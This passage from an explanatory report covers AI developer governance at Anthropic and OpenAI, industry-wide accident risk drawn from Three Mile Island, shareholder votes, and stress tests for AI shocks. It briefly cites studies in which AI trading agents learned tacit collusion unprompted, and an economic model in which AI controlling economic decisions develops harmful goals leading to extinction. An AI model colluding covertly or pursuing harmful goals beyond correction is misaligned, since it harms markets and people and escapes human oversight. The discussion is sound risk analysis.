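Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that public benefit status doesn't by itself make a company's directors accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, which can appoint and remove four of its seven directors.

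According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's trustees have no authority over its strategy or daily management. They would therefore influence a release mainly through the directors they had chosen. In October one of the Trust's five seats was empty. The others belonged to the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and these backgrounds support that view.

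The seven founders control most other decisions through a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general votes and has no claim on profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more shares can't dilute it. If most founders can't agree, its votes follow those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

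Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The gifts would reduce their combined stake from roughly a tenth of the company to about 2%, but they would keep 50.1% of the votes. With less money at stake, the founders would have less reason to rush out a dangerous model for profit, but they would also lose less if an accident ruined the company. Public shareholders would therefore depend more on the founders' character than on their financial interests.

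The rules for changing the Trust matter as much as its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In the 2026 structure, according to Mowshowitz, founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. Employees get a special class of share that votes only on certain limited matters. Many also have much of their wealth in Anthropic stock, so they may not side with the Trust if a pause would lower the stock's price.

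#### OpenAI's structure

OpenAI also has a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The table draws mainly on the comparison of the two companies in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The Foundation chooses all of them |
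| Does the controlling body profit? | The Trust has no economic stake, but the founders own ordinary shares | The Foundation owns 26% of the company |
| Who decides on a release? | Management, under the board's general supervision | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group |
| Who has explicit power to halt one? | A law professor who studied the prospectus saw no rule sending the decision to the board | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
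| Main weakness | Founders and employees can overrule the Trust | Many Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |

OpenAI's committee has the stronger formal power. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Both arrangements reduce the conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, still doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the potential for profits. She adds that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI is governed, because the law doesn't require it to publish much.

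A board's formal power can also fail when the board uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman returned, and most of the directors responsible left. The episode shows that staff and investors can reverse a board's decision when they have a lot of money at stake. It didn't test a safety veto, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, caused the dismissal.

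The formula shows why a board's willingness to use a veto matters as much as its authority to do so. Suppose a veto would halve a 2% hazard rate if the board used it whenever it should, raising the example company's value from 600 to 667. If the board would give in three times out of four, the hazard rate would fall only to 1.75% and the value would rise only to 615. An assessor should ask whether a board or committee has ever delayed a product, what the delay cost the company, and whether the people responsible kept their positions.

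### Protection or discount

Rolfes gave Anthropic's governance 8.0 out of 10 in June, before anyone outside the company knew how much control the founders would have. The score could be between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus came out, the widest range of the five measures in the note. Governance counted for 20% of the overall score, so a fall to 5.5 would have lowered Anthropic's total from 8.2 to 7.7, still far above OpenAI's 4.8.

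The note counted Anthropic's governance as a strength because its structure is simpler than OpenAI's. But it also listed the company's legal duty to its mission as a structural risk, and warned that unclear terms could delay the offering by 60 to 90 days. It did not score whether the board could stop an unsafe model, so it would be a mistake to read the 8.0 as a safety rating.

Multiplying such scores by a price per point would also be a mistake. Investors were paying $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion per point for OpenAI, but only $15.1 billion per point for the software company Databricks, which had the highest score.

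Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if the status drew attention again, as it arguably did during the Pentagon dispute. Whether a discount is justified depends on the hazard rate, λ. Suppose the directors spend 5% of cash flow on safety work that an ordinary company would skip, and this halves λ. If λ was 2%, the example company's value rises from 600 to 633, so a premium is justified. If λ was only 0.5%, the value falls from 706 to 691, and a discount of about 2% is fair.

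Comparisons with other listed companies can't settle how to value Anthropic's safety and governance. The next largest public benefit corporation on the US stock market, the software maker Veeva Systems, is worth about $40 billion, and no accident with its products could cause harm close to the scale Anthropic warns about.

There is more evidence on founder control, which Anthropic planned partly to shield its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In Jay Ritter's data, which Lichtenberg cites, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. On average, then, investors did not lose out by buying shares with weak voting rights. But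 founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns. Most of these companies also sold products that could not cause a catastrophe, so their returns are weak evidence of whether founders would stop one.

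## Why one company's safety affects the whole industry's value

An AI developer can lose value because of an accident at a rival. Legislators who can't tell whether other models share the same fault may restrict all of them. Customers may lose trust in the technology as well as in the company that failed. Shareholders and lenders may decide that such accidents are more likely than they had thought and demand a higher return from every developer, which would make new data centres more expensive to finance. The hazard rate in a developer's valuation should therefore account for accidents at other companies.

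No AI accident has yet been big enough for economists to measure these effects. The US nuclear industry has had an accident that big, and economists have studied how it affected companies that were not involved.

### What Three Mile Island cost other utilities

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania suffered serious damage. ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island* reports that more than 100,000 people fled, but that the plant contained most of the radiation and the effects on health were negligible. Any losses at other utilities must have come mainly from fear and from what regulators did next.

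*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) describes an earlier study of 83 electric utilities by Bowen, Castanias and Daley. The utilities' shares fell by 4% on average in the five weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. Shares fell by 6.6% for utilities that got at least a fifth of their capacity from nuclear power, and by 6.9% for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the damaged reactor. The small difference suggests that investors saw a problem with nuclear power rather than with one supplier.

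Aktar's analysis covers 88 utilities over four trading days. Each extra 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity was associated with a further loss of about 0.5%. Utilities that were building reactors lost another 1.4 percentage points, and those already in trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost another 2.6. So the biggest losses came where the regulator had the most power to add costs. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, US utilities lost 2.1% in about three days, or more than $7 billion, although almost all their reactors used a different design. Utilities without nuclear power lost almost nothing. An AI accident in another country could affect American developers in the same way.

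The losses may not have lasted. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks and found no persistent abnormal returns in either group. Only the shares of the plant's owner, General Public Utilities, collapsed. Their weekly abnormal returns added up to −122% after a year (a sum of weekly returns can fall below −100%).

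But this test was unlikely to detect a moderate loss. The nuclear group's weekly volatility roughly doubled, to 2.1%, and market movements explained little of it. At that volatility, the group's abnormal return over 60 weeks would have to exceed about 30% to be statistically significant. Even the 6.6% loss over five weeks is significant only when measured against the lower volatility from before the accident. The share prices make an industry-wide loss plausible but don't establish its size.

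Volatility also doubled at utilities with no reactors, while betas barely changed. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, a companion study, concludes that a nuclear accident is a firm-specific risk with little effect on a diversified portfolio. If so, shareholders would have had no reason to demand a higher return, but lenders did demand one. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found that risk premiums rose on bonds throughout the industry, and Aktar adds that they rose much more for nuclear utilities. This is the best evidence that one company's accident makes capital more expensive for the rest of the industry.

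Regulation imposed a more direct cost. According to *Three Mile Island-2* (1982), the required safety changes cost around $50 million per plant. If every one of the 69 reactors in service at the end of 1979 incurred that cost, the total was about $3.5 billion, more than three times the estimated $975 million for cleaning up the damaged reactor.

People often blame the accident for ending the construction of reactors in the United States, but the figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* don't support such a simple account:

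| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1974 | 70 | 9 | 37 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 2 |

Reactor orders had collapsed four years before the accident, and cancellations rose only slightly afterward, from about nine a year to ten. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* describes how utilities deferred about half of all nuclear projects in 1974 alone because their finances had worsened and they expected lower demand. The accident probably helped prevent a recovery. The government issued no construction permits from 1980 to 2011, according to the *Annual Energy Review 2011*. But utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, and the number in service rose to 112 by 1990.

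Other AI developers could lose less than the utilities did, or more. They could lose less because AI customers can switch to a competitor, while most utilities were local monopolies. After a small accident, the other developers might gain more from new business than they lose through regulation. They could lose more because a developer such as Anthropic has almost no business besides AI, while a utility could burn coal or gas instead of using nuclear power. Three Mile Island also injured almost nobody, and a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help would bring a much harsher response. A loss of 4% to 7% is therefore a poor guide to what other developers would lose.

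### Four developers and one shared danger

When an accident at one developer harms all of them, each developer has too little reason to prevent its own accidents. Suppose four equal developers each have the cash flow of 30 and the r − g of 4% used in the previous section. Together they create a 2% yearly hazard of an accident that would halve the value of all four, whichever of them caused it. Each contributes 0.5 percentage points of that hazard and is worth 30 / (0.04 + 0.02 × 0.5) = 600.

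If one firm halves its contribution, the shared hazard falls to 1.75%. If this cost nothing, each firm's value would rise from 600 to 30 / 0.04875, or about 615. The four would gain about 62 in total, but the firm that made the change would gain only about 15. It would therefore give up at most 2.5% of its cash flow to do so, since 29.25 / 0.04875 is 600. If all four halved their contributions, the hazard would fall to 1%, and each could give up 10% of its cash flow and still be worth 600.

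A measure that costs between 2.5% and 10% is worth taking for the four together but not for any one of them alone. Here are the values if it costs 5%:

| Firms that act | Shared hazard | Value of a firm that acts | Value of a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | | 600 |
| 1 | 1.75% | 585 | 615 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 600 | 632 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 616 | 649 |
| 4 | 1% | 633 | |

Whatever the others do, a firm is worth about 15 more if it leaves the safety work to them. If all four firms do this, each is worth 600 instead of 633. Economists call this a free-rider problem. It also gives a commercial reason for Anthropic's position that it will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

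The problem is smaller if the firm at fault suffers most, as the owner of Three Mile Island did. Suppose an accident would destroy the firm that caused it and cut the value of the other three by a third. Each firm is still worth 600, but it would now give up 5% of its cash flow, twice as much as before, to halve its own contribution to the risk of an accident. The more an accident turns customers and regulators against the whole technology, the less a developer gains from its own care.

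Companies can also agree to check one another. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* says the nuclear industry began a new era of self-monitoring and self-governance after Three Mile Island. In the example, an agreement that made all four firms act would be worth 33 to each of them. But any one firm would gain another 15 by breaking it, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties.

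### Why an owner of all four might want them to act

An investor who owns equal stakes in the four firms doesn't care which one benefits. For this investor, the firms are worth a total of 2,400 if none of them acts and 2,533 if all four do, and a cost of up to 10% of cash flow at each would be acceptable. A diversified owner's financial interest is therefore closer than any single company's to the joint interest of the industry. Law professors such as Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia have made this case for "systematic stewardship", with climate change as a main example.

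Advocates of AI oversight don't always argue that one company's safety affects the whole industry's value. In a proposal listed in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, investors asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, to write AI oversight into a board committee's charter. They said this would make harm less likely and reduce what Alphabet might have to pay for it. That gives even shareholders who own only Alphabet stock a reason to vote for the proposal.

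Competition law limits what a shareholder can ask of competing developers. A developer can decide on its own to spend more on safety, but rivals that agree to delay their products may break the law. A shareholder who makes the same request to all four, and tells each what the others have promised, could look like the organiser of such an agreement. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. Asking each developer to publish its test results is legally much safer than asking all of them to release fewer models.

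Fund managers also have little to gain. Suppose the values in the example are in billions of dollars and an index fund owns 5% of each developer. If all four act, the fund's investors gain about $6.7 billion. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would collect only $3.3 million a year more in fees, and competing index funds would gain as much without their managers doing any work. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst are known for this criticism of index funds. UAO Research (2026) accepts it as one limit on what diversified investors can achieve through stewardship.

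A manager's clients may disagree too, so one vote can't satisfy all of them. FF News reports that 72% of surveyed customers of the pension provider PensionBee thought shareholders should use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. Other clients may want their fund to stay out of such questions, or may plan to sell in two years and prefer faster growth.

The most serious objection is that diversified owners also expect to profit from faster AI. Suppose the rest of the portfolio is worth 40,000, and joint safety work delays AI enough to lower that by 0.5%. The owner loses 200 on the rest of the portfolio and gains only 133 on the developers. But if an accident would also permanently take 1% off the rest of the portfolio, halving the hazard adds back about 100, which makes the safety work worthwhile again. Nobody knows either percentage well enough to say whether the gains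 would exceed the losses. Diversified owners therefore have no reason to free-ride, but they won't necessarily favour caution.

### How shareholders have voted

Most shareholder proposals on AI have asked for reports, and nearly all the votes have been lopsided. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis advises investors on how to vote. The latest fall doesn't show that shareholders lost interest, because support for proposals that came back the next year hardly changed:

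| Proposal | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in how the company obtains and uses AI training data | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Same | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Effect of AI and data centres on emissions targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Average of all AI proposals | All three | 9.8% | 7.6% |

New and less popular proposals lowered the average. A request for Amazon to set up a worker-oriented AI council received 0.001% support, and the proposal to add AI oversight to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee received 3.7%. Glass Lewis concludes that investors hesitate to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

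Earlier proposals about AI-generated misinformation did better. One at Microsoft won 21% of the vote in December 2023, and the investment firm Arjuna Capital took similar ones to Meta and Alphabet the following spring, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025, a proposal that Alphabet study how AI-driven advertising affects human rights won 14.3%, according to PRI. UAO Research cites a count in which AI proposals at Apple and four other companies that year won support ranging from single digits to the low teens. That count evidently leaves out the 20.1% vote at Amazon, which some people would class as a climate vote.

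These votes are weak evidence of how investors view catastrophic risk. The subjects Glass Lewis describes include misinformation, discrimination, training data, energy and water, but not loss of control or AI-designed weapons. An investor might reject a report on water use and still want a developer to spend 5% of its cash flow on preventing a disaster.

Shareholders may also get fewer chances to vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals of all kinds from its ballot, but four still reached the ballot. In 2026 the SEC stopped reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude went to a vote. Texas now lets companies restrict who can submit a proposal, and more companies moved their legal home there this year than to any other state, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Post Season Report* (2026).

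#### What founder control hides

At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold special shares with ten votes each, enough to defeat any proposal. Alphabet's special shares make up 6.9% of its shares but carry 58.9% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that 37.6% of other investors' votes supported the training-data proposal, assuming all the special shares were voted against it. Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes, including 1.51 billion in favour. The special shares carried 8.36 billion votes, which leaves 4.01 billion from other investors.

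| Alphabet proposal, 2026 | Official result | Estimate without the ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The estimates are upper limits, because support among outside investors was lower if some holders of special shares didn't vote or voted in favour. Even at these limits, no AI proposal came close to a majority. Founder control would have blocked an AI proposal that most outside investors supported, but most didn't support one, although they apparently did vote against the founders over voting rights.

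Public shareholders of Anthropic will face a similar limit, since its founders hold 50.1% of general votes. Investors could have more influence by providing new money than by voting. A lender can refuse to finance a data centre unless the developer accepts independent safety tests, and the founders' votes can't override that refusal. But this works only if the developer can't easily find the money elsewhere. Demand for Anthropic's shares in November was so strong that an investor who insisted on safety conditions would probably have lost its place to another buyer.

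### The losses no portfolio contains

Even a fund that owned every company in the world would undercount the harm from a catastrophe. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a million people, the fund would lose the profits from their work and spending. Share prices would not reflect the rest of what their lives were worth to them and their families, or the loss to people not yet born.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) estimate how much consumption a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker acting for all of humanity, would give up to avoid extinction. In their low-risk case, AI takes over the economy's main decisions. There is a 1% chance that its goals are harmful from the start and humanity dies out immediately. Otherwise, there is a 1% chance that its goals become harmful later and it doesn't correct them, which leads to extinction after 50 years. The planner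 can remove both dangers by giving up a fixed share of everyone's consumption every year, forever.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner would give up at least 10%. Their results depend on how fast AI makes the economy grow and how heavily the planner discounts the future:

| Yearly growth with AI | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
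| 5% | 12% | 15% | 23% | 50% |
| 20% | 15% | 21% | 42% | 89% |
| 40% | 20% | 29% | 61% | 98% |

A diversified owner would give up far less than the planner to avoid the same dangers. A 1% chance of immediate extinction lowers the value of a portfolio by 1%. With the r − g of 4% from the earlier example, about 13.5% of the portfolio's value comes from cash flows more than 50 years away, so the later danger lowers it by only another 0.13%. The owner would therefore give up about 1.1% of yearly cash flow, less than a tenth of the planner's lowest figure.

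The two differ because the owner counts the loss of future payments, while the planner counts the loss of everything people would have got from being alive. The planner compares this with the much smaller loss of living slightly less well. In the model, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% cut in consumption hurts a rich person and a poor one equally. This corresponds to a risk aversion of 1, which is low. Growiec and Prettner call their estimates a lower bound because a more risk-averse planner would give up almost everything.

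These numbers are a lower bound only if the rest of the model is right. A planner who values consumption logarithmically has to choose a level of consumption at which being alive is no better than extinction. The published figures imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, which makes almost any life count as very good. If it were 1/100 of today's consumption, the 12% in the table would fall to about 6%, which is still more than five times what the diversified owner would pay.

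The estimates also assume that the payment buys complete safety. Growiec and Prettner call today's underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but a high willingness to pay doesn't by itself show how much to spend. If 1% of consumption would remove the danger, the planner should spend only that much. If no amount of research would reduce it, the planner should spend nothing on research and consider not building the AI.

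## Stress-testing portfolios and the financial system for AI shocks

Investors can work out what an accident at an AI developer would cost, even if they can't prevent it. A stress test assumes that a bad event has happened and adds up the losses. It doesn't require a probability, which helps when plausible hazard rates range from 0.1% to 10% a year. But it does require the size of each effect, such as how far share prices fall. For an ordinary recession, a bank can take these figures from past recessions. No large AI accident has happened yet, so the tester has to find them elsewhere.

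### Building a test without a history

A test has five steps:

1. Choose a trigger that is specific enough to have a date and a duration. "The US government halts the training of the most capable models for six months" will do, but "AI risk increases" won't.
2. Trace the channels through which the event would reach each holding, such as lost orders, unpaid debts or systems that stop working.
3. Set a size for each effect.
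4. Add up the losses across the portfolio.
5. Check who would then have to sell, and what those sales would do to prices.

The third step is the hardest, but past events with a similar mechanism can provide a starting figure. For example, the Nasdaq index lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, when investors gave up their hopes for internet companies without an accident or government ban to prompt them.

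If a portfolio has 35% in AI-related shares, and those fall by 50% while everything else falls by 10%, it loses 0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 10% = 24%. Nearly three quarters of that loss comes from the AI shares.

The investor can also start from a given loss and work out how far AI shares would have to fall to cause it, which regulators call a reverse stress test. A fund that would have to close after losing 30% reaches that point if its AI shares fall by 67% and its other holdings fall by 10%. As with the break-even hazard rate, the investor then only has to judge whether some event could cause a fall that large.

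Borrowing makes the loss larger and can force the investor to sell. In this example, the investor borrows half the money, and the lender requires the investor's own money to make up at least 40% of the value of the shares.

| | Shares | Debt | Investor's own money | Own money as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After the 24% fall | 76 | 50 | 26 | 34% |
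| After selling 11 to repay debt | 65 | 39 | 26 | 40% |
| After prices fall another 5% | 61.75 | 39 | 22.75 | 37% |

In the last row, other funds are selling for the same reason, which pushes prices down again. The investor has now lost about 55% instead of 24%, is below the lender's limit again, and has to sell about 5 more.

Funds have been borrowing more to buy these shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) said that hedge funds' balances with the brokers that finance their share trading had grown by about 40% in a year, and that the funds' positions had become more concentrated in industries such as semiconductors. Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the market's daily movement, held about $200 billion of US shares. If all of them doubled that movement, they would have to sell about $20 billion of shares after a 10% fall in one day to restore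 their ratio of debt to assets.

Markets had a small real test in November, when companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the recent swings larger by cutting their borrowing, but that little of the damage reached other markets. Forced selling therefore does make market swings larger, but nobody knows how far its effects would spread after a bigger shock.

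### Where an AI shock would spread

Many investors own more AI shares than they think. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 in June 2026 by the Bank of England's broad definition, compared with a quarter in 2022. In the example shock, an S&P 500 fund would therefore lose 30% today, compared with 20% four years ago. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, so a global index fund has roughly a quarter of its money in US AI companies alone. The tester should therefore check what every fund holds.

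Bonds are a second channel. The companies with the largest data centres, known as hyperscalers, are on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and other commitments total just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and is not an estimate of losses, so a stress test that used it as the damage from an AI crash would be badly wrong.

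Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings. Weaker borrowers are a greater worry, and they have also moved into AI quickly. AI companies accounted for only 1% of an index of risky US corporate bonds at the end of 2025, but for 41% of new issues in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit (loans that funds make directly to companies) financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Bond investors have begun to charge lower-rated borrowers linked to AI more because they see them as riskier.

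Much of this debt also lasts longer than the equipment it depends on. Loans for data centre buildings have typically run for more than ten years, but a building may become outdated much sooner if it can't house the latest chips. If the owner still owes 60 on a data centre when its tenant leaves, and can sell it for only 40, the lenders lose up to 20 even though the building is undamaged.

Suppliers that finance their own customers can lose in several ways at once. A chipmaker might invest in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both the investment and the orders. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4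 trillion of promised revenue. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that Wu calls the danger a "triple whammy". A stress test that shocks revenue, share stakes and debt separately would miss that all three depend on the same few companies.

Companies also share technology. Suppose twenty lenders each use an AI model that has a 5% chance of misjudging a certain type of borrower. If the models err independently, the chance that five or more lenders make the mistake is about 0.3%. If all twenty use the same model, the chance that they all make it is 5%. Each lender's chance of error is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

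### Three triggers linked to safety

A government-ordered halt to training would hurt some AI companies more than others. Chipmakers would lose orders, as investors seem to have expected when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but developers could keep selling access to their existing models. The length of the halt matters a great deal, because a company can postpone a chip order for three months but may cancel it if nobody knows when training will resume. The government order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June shows how quickly a government can act.

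In a stress test of a cyberattack on a shared provider, the main assumption to set is how long the systems stay down. A fund might owe its broker $3 million on Tuesday and expect $5 million from a bank that can't make payments until Friday. The fund has lost nothing, but it may have to sell shares to pay the broker on time. The tester should therefore list what each institution has to pay on each day of the outage, as well as what its assets are worth.

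AI makes the attack more plausible and also gives defenders more flaws to fix. By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers, according to the Bank of England. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. A bank that rushes to install so many fixes can cause its own outage. The weaknesses in encryption announced in December are a reminder that many providers can share one flaw.

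The third trigger is an error that many firms' AI agents make at the same time, such as taking a false report as true and selling the same shares. Prices might recover quickly. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US shares down by about 9% within the day, and they regained most of that within the hour. Investors without debt could have ignored the fall, but borrowers whose lenders closed their positions at the bottom would have been left with a permanent loss.

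To compare the triggers, split the example portfolio into five groups. The falls below are illustrative.

| Holding | Share of portfolio | Training halt | Attack on a shared provider | Common trading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 15% | −60% | −10% | −20% |
| Cloud and software companies | 15% | −20% | −30% | −20% |
| AI developers | 5% | −60% | −20% | −20% |
| Banks | 10% | −10% | −30% | −20% |
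| Everything else | 55% | −5% | −10% | −15% |
| **Whole portfolio** | 100% | **−18.8%** | **−15.5%** | **−17.3%** |

A halt and a cyberattack cause similar total losses but call for different remedies, which a single "AI risk" scenario would have hidden. If an investor who feared a halt moved all the money in chips and data centres into bank shares, the loss in a halt would shrink from 18.8% to 11.3%, but the loss in a cyberattack would grow from 15.5% to 18.5%.

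### Experiments with AI traders

According to the Bank of England, trading firms mostly use the more autonomous AI systems for research, coding and surveillance, and not yet to trade without human involvement. Evidence about how these systems would behave in a market therefore comes mainly from experiments.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee ran a classic herding experiment with large language models. In the experiment, traders decide in turn whether to buy or sell an asset of unknown value. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint, which is right more often than not. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The models relied mostly on their own hints and made more rational decisions than people had in earlier studies. They could still herd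 when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit and copying others was the profitable choice.

This result is reassuring about imitation but not about common errors, because the experiment gave each agent its own hint. Twenty funds that ask the same model to interpret the same news in effect share one hint, so they can all sell at once without copying each other.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that knew something about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. Aggressive trading reveals that knowledge through the price, which reduces everyone's profit. The traders learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

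The trading programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish a rival when the price revealed its aggressive trading. In others, a program tried an aggressive strategy, lost money through bad luck and wrongly gave up on it. The second is closer to the trigger in the stress test, because the programs share a bias but have no strategy to coordinate. But these were fairly simple learning programs in a stylised market, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to today's AI agents.

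Central banks have started their own work. In a letter published in April, Bank of England Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the work could also explore how to design agents' goals to take account of public policy. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements aim to observe language-model agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market. The most useful comparison would be between a market where all agents run on the same model and one where they run on different models.

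### What the authorities have tested

The most detailed official scenario comes from Bank of England staff, who studied a collapse in AI valuations that begins in the United States. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra yield on corporate bonds rises by 350 basis points, and the dollar weakens persistently. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs for companies cause about half of that fall, and lower share prices about 36%.

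The Bank concluded that UK banks could cope, because they had already passed tests in 2024 and 2025 with worse economic effects. Investors can learn little from this about their own losses. If AI companies make up half of the US market and it falls 45%, they could lose 70% while the rest lose 20%. The example portfolio would then lose 37.5% instead of 24%. Bonds would not protect investors much either. A corporate bond with a single payment due in seven years would lose about 22% of its price if its yield rose by 350 basis points.

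Two assumptions may make the result look too favourable. The first is that government bond markets keep working throughout, and the Bank accepts that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. The second is that shares fall over a year and a half. If they fell as far in six weeks, funds would have much less time to reduce their debts, and more of them would be forced to sell.

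The Bank can study that kind of selling with a system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how banks, funds and insurers would respond to the same stress and how their responses would affect one another. In the first exercise, banks lent for shorter periods and demanded more collateral just as funds needed cash. The Bank is now running a second exercise on private markets, which have become an important source of money for AI.

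For cyber risk, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee described three possible futures. In the best, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, though under constant strain. In the second, large firms protect themselves, but an attack or a precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many of them at once. In the worst, unfixed flaws pile up until a system-wide event becomes much more likely. The scenarios don't include loss estimates, so an investor who wants to use them has to add assumptions about how long an outage would last and what payments it would block.

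By November the committee was more worried that the dangers might combine. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. It still judges that the UK financial system has been resilient.

Other authorities have mostly identified weaknesses. The IMF's Vamvakidis and Wu name three main risks to markets: a correction in AI shares, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. These risks can worsen one another, since higher yields reduce the present value of the AI profits investors expect many years from now.

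The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-banks. It also warns about heavy reliance on a few technology providers. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that disappointing news about financing, or competition from cheaper models, could undermine the earnings investors expect.

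The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed similar concerns in 2024: dependence on a few providers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. In June 2026 it began consulting on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. These practices may make an accident less likely, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how much the financial system would lose in one.

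### When harm turns into disappointment

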